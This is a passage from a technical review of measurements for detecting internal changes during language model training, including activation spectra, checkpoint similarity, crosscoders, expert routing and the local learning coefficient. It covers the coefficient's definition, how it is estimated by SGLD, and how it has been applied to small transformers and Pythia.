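A related statistic changes abruptly near the start of training. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions the activations use within each of 96 documents and how far each document's average activation lies from the average of the others. In the later layers of eight finished models, the two measurements fell within the same small region.

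In Pythia-1.4B, almost none of the later-layer measurements were inside this region at step 256, but the vast majority were at step 512. Pythia has no checkpoints in between, so the jump could have taken up to 256 steps, or 0.54 billion tokens. It came before the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, so it probably marks a different change. Being in the region is not a reliable sign of training, because the untrained model at step 0 was in it too. To distinguish the trained model from the untrained one, Song and colleagues had to measure how the statistics changed from layer to layer.

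Some spectral statistics settle too early to be useful for most of a run. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) fits a decay exponent to the sorted scores that Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B assign to possible next tokens. The exponent was already 1.48 to 1.50 by step 8,000 and changed little over the remaining 94% of training, ending at 1.57 and 1.62.

*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) provides better evidence that spectra contain information the loss lacks. The researchers trained models with different batch sizes to the same loss and found that their activation spectra still differed. They also measured α early in training, fitting it only to lower-ranked directions, such as the 100th to the 200th. Among models with the same architecture, those with a lower early α tended to need fewer tokens to reach the target loss. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for 12-layer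 models and 0.95 for larger models with up to 3.57 billion parameters.

These correlations come from comparing at most six batch sizes per architecture. With four, a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in 24, but the result held across many architectures. It concerns training efficiency, and it suggests another source of false alarms, because increasing the batch size during a run may shift the spectrum without a new circuit forming.

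### Comparing activations between checkpoints

Developers can also compare checkpoints directly by running the same text through both. For activation vectors *a* and *b* from the same layer and token, the cosine similarity is

*a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Averaging it over many reference examples gives one number for each pair of checkpoints. Each checkpoint can be compared with the previous one during training, but wider gaps between them tend to lower the similarity.

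Cosine similarity can also fall even when the relationships between inputs stay the same. If training rotated every activation vector by 90 degrees in a two-dimensional space, the similarity would drop to 0 but the angles between different inputs wouldn't change. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this by comparing how similar the inputs are to one another at each checkpoint. As *Logic Before Language* (2026) notes, rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't affect CKA. Logging both measures would help distinguish a rotation from a change in how the model separates its inputs.

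### Choosing checkpoints for a crosscoder

Because these measurements are cheap, developers can use them to decide where to apply costlier methods. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, plotted the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations between all pairs of checkpoints, alongside accuracy on grammatical minimal pairs. They looked for points where either measure shifted:

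| Model | Checkpoints selected (training tokens) | What the measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128M and 4B, with a smaller shift at 1B |
| OLMo-1B (first generation) | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | several separate shifts up to 33B, then activations kept changing while accuracy was mostly flat |
| BLOOM-1B (multilingual) | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | accuracy jumped by 6B and levelled off after 55B, while activations continued to change slightly |

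In OLMo-1B, activation similarity therefore showed change that the accuracy curve missed. The researchers then trained crosscoders on two or three of these checkpoints at a time. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features shared across checkpoints, where a feature is a pattern in the activations that ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the text. For each token, the crosscoder reads the activations *a*_c from every checkpoint *c* and computes a single list of feature strengths:

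*f* = ReLU(Σ_c *E*_c *a*_c + *b*),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and the matrices *E*_c and vector *b* are learned. A separate matrix for each checkpoint then reconstructs its activations from *f*. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Because the strengths are shared, a feature can be followed from one checkpoint to the next even if its direction in the activations has changed.

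For each feature, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing it would reduce the model's preference for the grammatical verb at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the feature's total across checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns describing people scored 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion, so it mattered most at the middle checkpoint. Important features at 1 billion tokens included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans". By 286 billion, they included detectors for broader categories such as prepositions.

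Many features were important at only one of the last two checkpoints, although accuracy was about the same at both. This suggests Pythia-1B continued to change how it handled agreement after accuracy levelled off. The importance estimates come from gradients, which only approximate the effect of removing a feature.

The study also doesn't show that the low-compute measurements picked better checkpoints than an arbitrary choice would, because it includes no comparison with checkpoints from quiet stretches of training. Still, selecting checkpoints this way could save considerable compute. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours on one GPU, which is too long to repeat for every checkpoint in a suite.

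In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) covered more of training by fitting each crosscoder to 32 Pythia checkpoints at once, using one middle layer from each of the 160M and 6.9B models. To find when a feature appeared, they tracked the size of its entries in each checkpoint's reconstruction matrix, which are near zero when the feature is absent. In the 160M model, a linear probe tended to detect the feature better when these entries were larger (their size had an average correlation of −0.87 with the probe's error).

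Some features existed in the untrained model and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly. Before that, the models mainly learned the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Around the same step, most features rotated to a direction nearly perpendicular to their earlier one. A drop in cosine similarity at that point would partly reflect this rotation.

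In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Features for the induction pattern mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 21 to 210 billion tokens. This is much later than when Olsson and colleagues found induction heads forming. Both dates could be right, because a head can produce many features, and the more specialised ones may form long after the head starts working. But a developer who used these features alone to date the structural change could place it far too late.

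Ge and colleagues also tested their features by removing them. In the 160M model, a few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore performance on tasks including subject-verb agreement and induction, which is evidence that the model uses these features. However, their crosscoders can only be used in replay because they learn from early and late checkpoints together.

### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. These selections are another kind of statistic that needs no labels, and they show which parts of the network process a text.

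Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model of this type. They selected training texts whose loss had fallen to a low level and stayed close to its final value, which they called memorised. They then computed two measures:

- **Pathway distance** compares the experts used for two texts. At each layer, the researchers ranked the experts by their average routing weight for the text and kept the highest until the weights added up to 0.7. They wrote the choices as a string, such as "3,1-7" for a two-layer model, and counted the edits needed to turn one text's string into the other's. Changing "3,1-7" into "3,5-7" takes one edit.
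- **Pathway consistency** compares successive layers for a single text. Each expert has a vector that the router uses to score it. The researchers averaged these vectors at each layer, weighted by the routing, and calculated the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers.

The printed formula for consistency subtracts the similarity from 1, so higher values mean less consistent routing. The reported results use the opposite convention, so anyone reproducing them would need to reverse the sign.

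Pathway distance was low early in training, when most texts took nearly the same route, and rose as the model learned individual texts. After the loss on a group of texts had converged, distance fell and consistency rose. Distance fell most steeply in the early layers but increased in the last one. The fall occurred between texts from the same field but not between mathematics and code, so a general change in how evenly the router used the experts is a less likely cause.

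Li, Fan and Zhou conclude that the two measures track generalisation after training loss stops being informative. They lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then compared the measures with accuracy in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. Correlations with accuracy were −0.93 to −0.98 for distance, 0.92 to 0.99 for consistency, and −0.07 to 0.79 for training loss.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers used only checkpoints after accuracy had begun a sustained rise, so shared drift alone could produce strong correlations. The paper compares the measures only with losses, and omits the obvious comparison with the number of training steps. The correlations also seem to rest on very few data points. The rank correlation of 0.9487 reported for mathematics and chemistry is exactly what four checkpoints would give if two tied on one measure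 and the order were otherwise perfect. Five checkpoints with one such tie would give 0.9747, the value reported for common sense.

The method would also need changes to work during training, because identifying memorised texts requires their loss at the final checkpoint. Developers could instead track a fixed set of texts using the weights the router already produces. A change in routing means that different parameters are processing the text, but two experts may do nearly the same thing. Developers would have to intervene on the experts to show that the computation had changed.

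### Predicting the swings in generalisation

In their May 2026 post, Wen and colleagues tested five label-free measures against the behavioural swings they had found in OLMo 3 and Apertus. Four summarised the spectrum of activations or gradients on the test examples, and the fifth measured how similar the examples' gradients were. They correlated each measure at each layer with the probability of correct answers across checkpoints, then reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

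The best-layer correlations, averaged over 14 datasets, were between 0.45 and 0.54, but a random measure reached 0.4 under the same procedure. The baseline is this high because the procedure picks the best of many layers. With 30 checkpoints, for example, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the largest of 32 independent ones would average nearly 0.4. Real layers aren't independent, but picking the best one still inflates the correlation.

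Some measures reached 0.7 to 0.9 on particular datasets and showed no relationship on others. Activation rank did not correlate with generalisation in a consistent direction. The correlation was positive in some layers, and within a single layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have either high or low rank. This contradicts the idea that models generalise better when their activations occupy fewer dimensions.

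The negative result doesn't rule out the phases that Li, Agrawal and colleagues reported. They compared RankMe with accuracy that improved over an entire run, whereas Wen and colleagues looked at answers that could reverse between neighbouring checkpoints. A slowly changing statistic could follow the long-term improvement and miss the reversals. To detect reversals, developers would need to choose the layer and expected direction of change before looking at the behavioural scores, then test that choice on a different run.

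## How the local learning coefficient is defined and estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the parameter values near a model's current ones. It measures how quickly the set of values that perform almost as well shrinks as the allowed difference in performance gets smaller. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter values give the same outputs. His original coefficient covers the whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the region around a single trained network and introduced an estimator that runs on large networks. The LLC is defined exactly, but estimates for language models depend on estimator settings that the theory doesn't fix.

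### Volume near a minimum

Take a setting *w*₀ at a local minimum, meaning that no nearby setting has a lower loss. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at *w*₀. As ε approaches zero,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(*m*−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, *c* is a constant, and *m* is a positive integer called the multiplicity. In the simplest case *m* is 1 and the logarithm drops out. Halving ε then divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a good enough setting.

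| Loss | Settings within ε of the minimum | Volume | λ | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | *w* between ±ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | *w* between ±ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | a strip along the line *u* = −*v* | about 2.8ε^(1/2) within distance 1 of the origin | 1/2 | 1 |
| *u*² + *v*² | a disc of radius ε^(1/2) | πε | 1 | 1 |

For *w*², lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 narrows the acceptable range from ±0.1 to ±0.01. For *w*⁴, which is flatter near zero, the range narrows only from ±0.32 to ±0.1. The loss (*u* + *v*)² is zero everywhere on the line *u* = −*v*, where the two parameters cancel. Only moving off the line raises the loss, so λ is the same as for *w*² even with two parameters.

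The logarithm matters where sets of minima cross, as they do for the loss (*uv*)², which is zero on both axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area where the loss is below ε is ε^(1/2) · (4 + 2 ln(1/ε)), so λ is 1/2 and *m* is 2. This loss arises in a tiny network that multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, when the correct output is always zero.

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, as with *u*² + *v*², λ equals *d*/2, where *d* is the number of parameters. That is why classical statistics can measure complexity by counting parameters. For neural networks, *d*/2 is only an upper limit, and λ also depends on the training data (Furman and Lau, 2024, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*). Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1.9 million parameters, for which *d*/2 is about 930,000, but their LLC estimates were around 1,000.

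Curvature is a different quantity from the LLC. The loss 100*w*² is 100 times as curved as *w*², and its acceptable range is 0.2ε^(1/2) instead of 2ε^(1/2), so only the constant *c* differs and the LLC is 1/2 for both. Curvature is zero at the minimum of both *w*⁴ and *w*⁶, although their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/6. In many networks, doubling the weights into a layer and halving the weights out of it can change the curvature while leaving every output the same. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of this kind do not affect the LLC.

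The LLC reflects how precisely a particular model's parameters must be set to implement a solution, so a low LLC does not mean that the model has found a simple algorithm in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter *w* that adds *w*⁸ times its input to (1 − *w*⁸) times the output of a random lookup table. The lookup table solution, at *w* = 0, has an LLC of 1/16, compared with 1/2 for copying the input at *w* = 1, because *w* can move quite far from zero before *w*⁸ makes any difference.

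### From volume to average loss

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The estimator uses the loss at sampled neighbours of the checkpoint instead:

estimated LLC = *n*β × (average loss at the neighbours − loss at the checkpoint).

Here *n* is the number of data points and β is the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The probability density of drawing a neighbour *w* is proportional to

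exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*₀‖²),

where *L* is the loss. The second term is the localisation term. It keeps the neighbours close to the checkpoint, and γ is its strength.

Without localisation (γ = 0), a short calculation gives the right answer for the first two losses in the table. For *w*², the density is proportional to exp(−*tw*²), where *t* = *n*β. This is a bell curve with variance 1/(2*t*). The average loss is therefore 1/(2*t*), and multiplying by *t* gives 1/2.

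For *w*⁴, the density is proportional to exp(−*tw*⁴). Integration by parts gives

∫ exp(−*tw*⁴) d*w* = 4*t* ∫ *w*⁴ exp(−*tw*⁴) d*w*.

Dividing both sides by the left-hand integral shows that the average of *w*⁴ is 1/(4*t*), and multiplying by *t* gives 1/4. In both cases *t* cancels, so the temperature has no effect on the answer.

The third loss, (*u* + *v*)², needs the localisation term because the neighbours could otherwise spread indefinitely along the line *u* = −*v*. With the term, the estimate is 2*t*/(4*t* + γ), which is close to 1/2 when γ is much smaller than *t*.

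### Sampling with SGLD

Researchers usually draw the neighbours with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent. With a step size *h*, the procedure is:

1. Compute the loss at the checkpoint *w*₀, and start a chain there by setting *w* = *w*₀.
2. Draw a batch of data, compute the loss and its gradient at *w*, and record the loss.
3. Take a gradient step downhill, of size (*h*/2) · *n*β · gradient.
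4. Add a pull back towards the checkpoint, (*h*/2) · γ · (*w*₀ − *w*).
5. Add random Gaussian noise with variance *h* to every parameter.
6. Return to step 2 with a new batch, and continue for hundreds or thousands of updates.
7. Run several chains with different noise. Average the losses from the later part of each, subtract the loss at the checkpoint and multiply by *n*β.

Steps 3 to 5 make one update. Without the noise, the chain would continue training the model. The noise tends to raise the loss while the gradient lowers it, and the loss levels off where the two balance. Recording the loss adds almost no computation, since it is already computed for the gradient. Disagreement between chains is a sign that the estimate is unstable. The chain changes the parameters, so a developer using SGLD during a run would need a separate copy of the model.

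SGLD computes gradients on small batches, so it lacks the guarantees of older sampling methods. On a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a method that computes every gradient on the full dataset. The two methods gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

### What goes wrong when the settings are wrong

For the loss *w*² without localisation, each update multiplies *w* by (1 − *ht*) and adds noise. The long-run estimate is therefore 1/(2 − *ht*), while the true value is 1/2. With *ht* = 0.01 the estimate is 0.503, which is accurate enough, but with *ht* = 1 it is 1, twice the true value. When *ht* is 2 or more, the chain does not converge and the loss grows without limit.

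Steps that are too small cause the opposite error, an underestimate, because the chain starts at the minimum of the loss and takes time to climb to its typical level. With *ht* = 0.01, the expected estimate from the 50th update alone is 0.32, and it reaches 0.50 by about the 300th. Researchers therefore discard the early part of each chain, called the burn-in. Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the recorded loss is flat, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

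They choose the step size using a diagnostic from an older sampling method that accepts or rejects each proposed step. They aim for an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value indicates numerical error, so the steps should be smaller, although their guide, as printed, recommends larger ones.

A single step size may not suit every direction. Suppose the loss is 10,000 times steeper in one direction than in another. A step size that gives *ht* = 0.1 in the steep direction gives only 0.00001 in the gentle one. The chain would then need about 150,000 updates in the gentle direction to get within 5% of its final loss. Preconditioning gives each parameter its own step size. The RMSProp version divides the step size by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Lau and colleagues tested a hand-set preconditioner on small networks. When they rescaled adjacent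 layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, the estimated LLC stayed the same.

If localisation is too weak, the chain can move into a region with lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative. If it is too strong, the neighbours stay so close to the checkpoint that the loss hardly affects where they go. For the loss *aw*², perfect sampling gives an estimate of *at*/(2*at* + γ), which is near 1/2 when *a* is large and near zero when *a* is small. Strong localisation therefore makes the estimate sensitive to curvature, which does not affect the true LLC.

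Choosing the inverse temperature β involves a similar compromise. A high value of *n*β confines the neighbours to a small region, as the definition requires, but it also magnifies errors in the average loss. With one million examples and the theoretically recommended β = 1/ln *n*, *n*β is about 72,000, so an error of 0.001 would shift the estimate by 72. With *n*β = 30, the same error would shift it by 0.03, but the neighbours would spread over a much larger region.

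Researchers have to hold all these settings fixed to compare checkpoints. For an image model, Lau and colleagues chose the settings in a calibration run, used them for every checkpoint, and removed the occasional failed or negative estimate by hand. In a live run, developers would have to choose settings that still work on checkpoints that don't exist yet.

### Restricting the estimate to a component or a kind of data

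Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced two narrower versions of the LLC and used them to study attention heads in a small transformer. The weight-refined LLC measures volume only in the parameters of one component, such as a single head, with all other parameters fixed at their checkpoint values. To estimate it, SGLD updates only that component.

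The data-refined LLC keeps all the parameters free but replaces the training data with another collection, such as computer code. SGLD uses that collection for both its gradients and the average loss. Researchers can also restrict both the parameters and the data. If a head contributes only to predictions about code, its parameters can change without affecting the loss on novels, so its LLC should be low on novels and higher on code.

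The weight-refined values of different components don't add up to the LLC of the whole model. For (*u* + *v*)² at the origin, holding *v* fixed leaves the loss *u*², which has an LLC of 1/2. Holding *u* fixed also gives 1/2, but the LLC for both parameters together is 1/2, not 1. The weight-refined values don't account for how one component can compensate for another.

### Gaps in the theory

The definition assumes that the model is at a local minimum, which is unlikely for a checkpoint taken during training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which applies the same estimator to reinforcement learning, also justifies interpreting the result as an LLC only near a local minimum. The problem is probably worse for the data-refined version, because there is no reason to expect a model trained on mixed text to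 be at a minimum for code alone.

If the loss around the checkpoint is linear with gradient *g*, perfect sampling gives an LLC estimate of −(*n*β)²‖*g*‖²/γ, so a steeper slope lowers the estimate. A scheduled fall in the learning rate often brings a model closer to a minimum, which reduces the slope. This could raise the estimated LLC without any structural change and mislead a developer.

There is also no proof that SGLD samples correctly from the region around a checkpoint in models like these. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that the existing proofs assume the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance. Even a loss as simple as *w*⁴ violates this assumption. Ignoring noise and localisation, one update multiplies *w* by (1 − 2*htw*²). Once *w*² exceeds 1/(*ht*), each update overshoots and lands further from zero, so the chain diverges. Smaller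 steps move this threshold further out but never remove it. Chains that stay near the checkpoint usually don't reach it, but no theorem explains why they sample that region as well as they seem to.

Watanabe's result applies to sampling within a strictly bounded region, but the localisation term only makes distant points less likely to be sampled. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still recovers the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they haven't proved this or worked out the conditions.

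Estimates also depend on temperature. In the worked cases, *n*β cancelled because each loss has the same shape at every scale. The loss 0.01*w*² + *w*⁴ behaves like *w*⁴ at a distance and like a quadratic very close to zero, so its true LLC is 1/2. Without localisation, perfect sampling gives about 0.27 when *n*β is 100 and 0.49 when it is one million. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, cite a proof that temperature controls the resolution at which the estimate measures the loss landscape. They could not get stable estimates for Pythia at the theoretically recommended β, and chose *n*β = 30 instead.

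### Tests on deep linear networks

Researchers can check the estimator against known values in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear steps in between. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the loss has large connected sets of minima. A formula by Miki Aoyagi gives the smallest LLC among these minima.

Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks in each of six size classes, from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. Their estimates were close to Aoyagi's values in every class, both at minima they had constructed and at minima found by training. However, Aoyagi's formula gives only a lower bound on the LLC at each minimum they tested.

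Furman and Lau also tracked a deep linear network as it learned its target in stages, with the rank of its overall matrix rising at each stage. The estimated LLC rose each time. This is a rare case where the internal change can be described exactly, but each stage was also visible in the loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the LLC adds information beyond the loss.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the uncertainty about the lower bound by constructing minima whose exact local learning coefficient (LLC) they could calculate. In networks of up to 100 million parameters, they did this for the most degenerate minima, which have the lowest LLC. For more typical minima, the calculation was feasible only up to about 10,000 parameters. They then compared five sampling methods.

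Each method was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where that method was accurate. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning worked over a wider range of step sizes and more reliably ranked networks in the correct order. Its failures were also easier to notice, because it returned impossibly large values or none at all when the steps were too big. In a small transformer, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values.

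In the small networks, plain SGLD estimated the coefficient accurately at typical minima but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp version overestimated it at typical minima but had little or no upward bias at the most degenerate ones. Both errors widen the estimated gap between typical and highly degenerate minima, so the estimates could exaggerate a change in the coefficient during training.

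In deep linear networks, the LLC at a minimum is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. This rule fails for *w*⁴, where it would give 1/2 but the LLC is 1/4. Success on deep linear networks is therefore no evidence that the estimator handles flatness like that of *w*⁴.

The settings differ greatly too. The last two rows of the table give the estimate that perfect sampling would produce for the one-parameter losses:

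| | Deep linear networks (Hitchcock and Hoogland) | Pythia (Urdshals and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| *n*β | about 72,000 | 30 |
| Localisation strength γ | 1 | 300 |
| Updates per chain | 50,000, with the first 90% discarded | 100 or 200 |
| Chains | 1 | 4 |
| Estimate for *w*² (true value 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Estimate for *w*⁴ (true value 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.001 |

A real network also has much steeper directions, which contribute almost their full amount to the estimate under the Pythia settings. For 1,000*w*², the estimate would be 0.498. But gentle directions contribute little, so a Pythia estimate could be far below the true LLC and could rise simply because some directions became steeper. Urdshals and colleagues expect a gap between estimated and true values. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their values for transformers are accurate, but they have reason to believe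 that the order is right, so that a head with a higher estimate than another also has a higher true LLC.

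## What local learning coefficient curves have shown

The main evidence that the LLC indicates structural change comes from small transformers, where researchers could check each change in the estimate against other measurements. The evidence is weaker in the Pythia models. The estimates mostly rose smoothly, and in a study of single components, standard sampling settings moved the parameters so far that the model stopped working.

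### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

| Stage | Steps | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | learns which token tends to follow which | predictions are closest to two-token statistics near the end of the stage |
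| LM2 | 900–6,500 | uses word order and learns common phrases | removing position information starts to hurt, and loss on common phrases improves |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads develop | two first-layer heads attend more to the preceding token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form | two second-layer heads attend back to earlier occurrences of a token, and in-context learning improves |
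| LM5 | from 17,000 | none found | |

For LM3 and LM4, the researchers measured attention on 10,000 sequences of random tokens but didn't disable the heads. The only intervention in the table was removing position information in LM2.

The LLC estimate rose during LM2 and began to fall at step 6,500, when LM3 started. This was about 2,000 steps before the induction heads began to form, which is a good result on the timing test, although preparation for the circuit had already begun in LM2. The LLC also added information in this model, because the stage boundaries were not clearly visible in the loss.

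When the researchers trained the model with five different seeds, LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run. In three of the runs, the procedure also split LM5 into further stages, which match no known structural change. The estimates are noisy late in training, so these extra boundaries may be false alarms, or they may mark changes that the other measurements didn't cover.

### How the boundaries are drawn

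The idea of dividing training at plateaus comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to all parameter settings instead of choosing one. With *n* training examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

*nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is the region's loss and λ its LLC. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another but an LLC that is higher by 10. The learner prefers the simpler, less accurate region until 0.01*n* = 10 ln *n*, at about 9,100 examples. It then switches to the more complex one, and the LLC jumps.

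Ordinary training adjusts a single parameter setting by following gradients, and nobody has proved that it must behave the same way. The standard account also describes switches to a higher LLC, so it doesn't explain why the LLC falls in LM3. A lower LLC at the same loss would reduce the sum above, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem.

Their procedure for finding boundaries has four steps:

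1. Fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates, using a Gaussian process (a statistical method for smoothing noisy data).
2. Calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero.
4. Where the curve slows down but doesn't reverse, mark a boundary if the slope is at its smallest in that stretch and below a chosen threshold.

The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the threshold and whether the time axis is logarithmic or ordinary. The choice of axis doesn't affect peaks and troughs, where the slope is zero either way, but it does affect places where the curve only slows. On a logarithmic time axis, an estimate rising by 0.001 per step has a slope of 1 at step 1,000 but 50 at step 50,000. A fixed threshold is therefore much harder to meet late in training, so a slow patch that counts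 as a boundary early on might not count later.

The procedure also depends on later checkpoints. The smoothing uses checkpoints before and after each point, and a developer can recognise a peak only after the curve has fallen. In a live run, developers would have seen the turn at step 6,500 some way into LM3. This could still have been before the induction heads formed, but only if the estimates were closely spaced and had little noise.

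Sampler settings are also hard to choose. For a second model, trained on regression problems, the researchers searched a broad range of settings on final checkpoints, then checked the chosen ones on earlier checkpoints. They warn that settings can work at the end of training but produce divergent estimates for earlier checkpoints.

### Changes that the loss barely shows

The regression model is a transformer with about 50,000 parameters. Each prompt contains pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a weighted sum of the entries of *x* plus noise, and the model has to predict *y* for a new *x*. The weights differ from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples.

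| Stage | Steps | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | learns to predict values near zero, the best guess without using the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | learns to infer the weights from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | gets worse on unusually large inputs, while many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | continues in the same way, and the collapse spreads to earlier normalisation layers |
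| LR5 | from 320,000 | none found |

The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are easy to see in the loss, so the LLC is not needed to find them. LR3 and LR4 are better evidence that it is useful. In these stages, the LLC estimate fell steeply while the model kept improving on typical prompts and became less reliable on unusual ones. A developer watching the loss would have had little reason to suspect the drop in reliability.

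The collapse of the normalisation weights is a plausible reason for the fall in the LLC. A normalisation layer rescales the activations and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. If that weight is zero, whatever earlier layers write to the dimension can't reach the output through that layer. Many parameters can then change without affecting the loss, which lowers the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, but they didn't test it by intervening on the weights.

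All five stages appeared in each of five runs with different seeds, with little variation. Curvature was tested as an alternative to the LLC, but the total curvature of the loss and its largest values in any direction revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages. Curvature began to fall around step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise around step 120,000 while the LLC was falling.

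The LLC of a whole model can't show which part is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used the weight-refined version to draw a separate curve for each attention head in a small two-layer transformer. Heads with different roles, including the induction heads, had different curves. The analysis also led the researchers to a previously undescribed circuit that predicts recurring groups of tokens. This is the best example so far of LLC estimates leading to a discovery, though the model was small enough for researchers to examine every head.

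Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the LLC of a whole model. A large model may form many circuits at once, and their effects on the curve could overlap.

### Smooth curves in Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. They left out later checkpoints because the original runs appeared unstable. The curves were irregular for the models with 14, 31 and 70 million parameters but rose smoothly for all the larger ones.

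The study was meant to measure complexity and didn't apply the boundary procedure. But the curves rose smoothly over this range, with no plateaus at which to divide training, so they marked no stages like those in the small models.

One reason may be that the curves start at step 2,000. This is close to the end of the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, so the stages most like LM1 to LM4 may have been largely over. The researchers could also have missed short plateaus between checkpoints.

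Other changes took place within the range. Ge and colleagues found that features for the induction pattern formed in Pythia-6.9B, and Biderman and colleagues found that the larger models' accuracy began to depend on term frequency. The LLC rose smoothly through both changes. The induction features formed at many different times, so the LLC of the whole model may have averaged over them.

At step 90,000, the smallest model, Pythia-14M, had a very large LLC estimate, which Urdshals and colleagues attribute to suspected training instability. An extreme estimate may therefore indicate a problem with training, even if no circuit has formed or disappeared.

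### The compressibility check

Nobody knows the true LLC of a Pythia model, so Urdshals and colleagues checked their estimates against how compressible the model is, which they could measure directly. A model in a small region of good parameter settings should need more precise parameters, and so should be harder to compress.

Suppose a developer rounds each of *d* parameters to a grid with spacing *h*. Each cell of the grid has a volume of about *h*^*d*. To keep the increase in loss below ε, the cell should be no larger than the volume of settings that meet this limit, which is roughly ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal and taking logarithms gives

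bits per parameter ≈ (λ/*d*) · log₂(1/ε).

With a fixed limit on the loss, the number of bits should therefore increase in proportion to λ. This argument is rough because a cell with the right volume may still have a shape that doesn't fit.

At each checkpoint, the researchers rounded the parameters to fewer and fewer evenly spaced levels and recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats. This number rose with the LLC estimate. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation (*R*² ≥ 0.98).

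The fits are evidence that a higher LLC estimate goes with a less compressible model, but they are weaker evidence for the formula itself. In the formula, the number of bits is proportional to the LLC, whereas the fits use the number of levels, which doubles with each extra bit. Over a narrow range, a straight line can fit either quantity.

The predicted size is also wrong. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of parameters. With an LLC of 300, a billion parameters and ε = 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000003 bits per parameter, but rounding each parameter to even two levels takes one bit. This failure is not surprising, because the formula strictly applies only as ε approaches zero and the estimates may be far below the true LLCs.

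For monitoring, the main weakness is that the training step predicts compressibility about as well as the LLC does. The researchers plotted the number of levels against the training step and got curves much like those against the LLC, which they expected because the LLC itself rises with the training step. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the LLC passes the added-value test.

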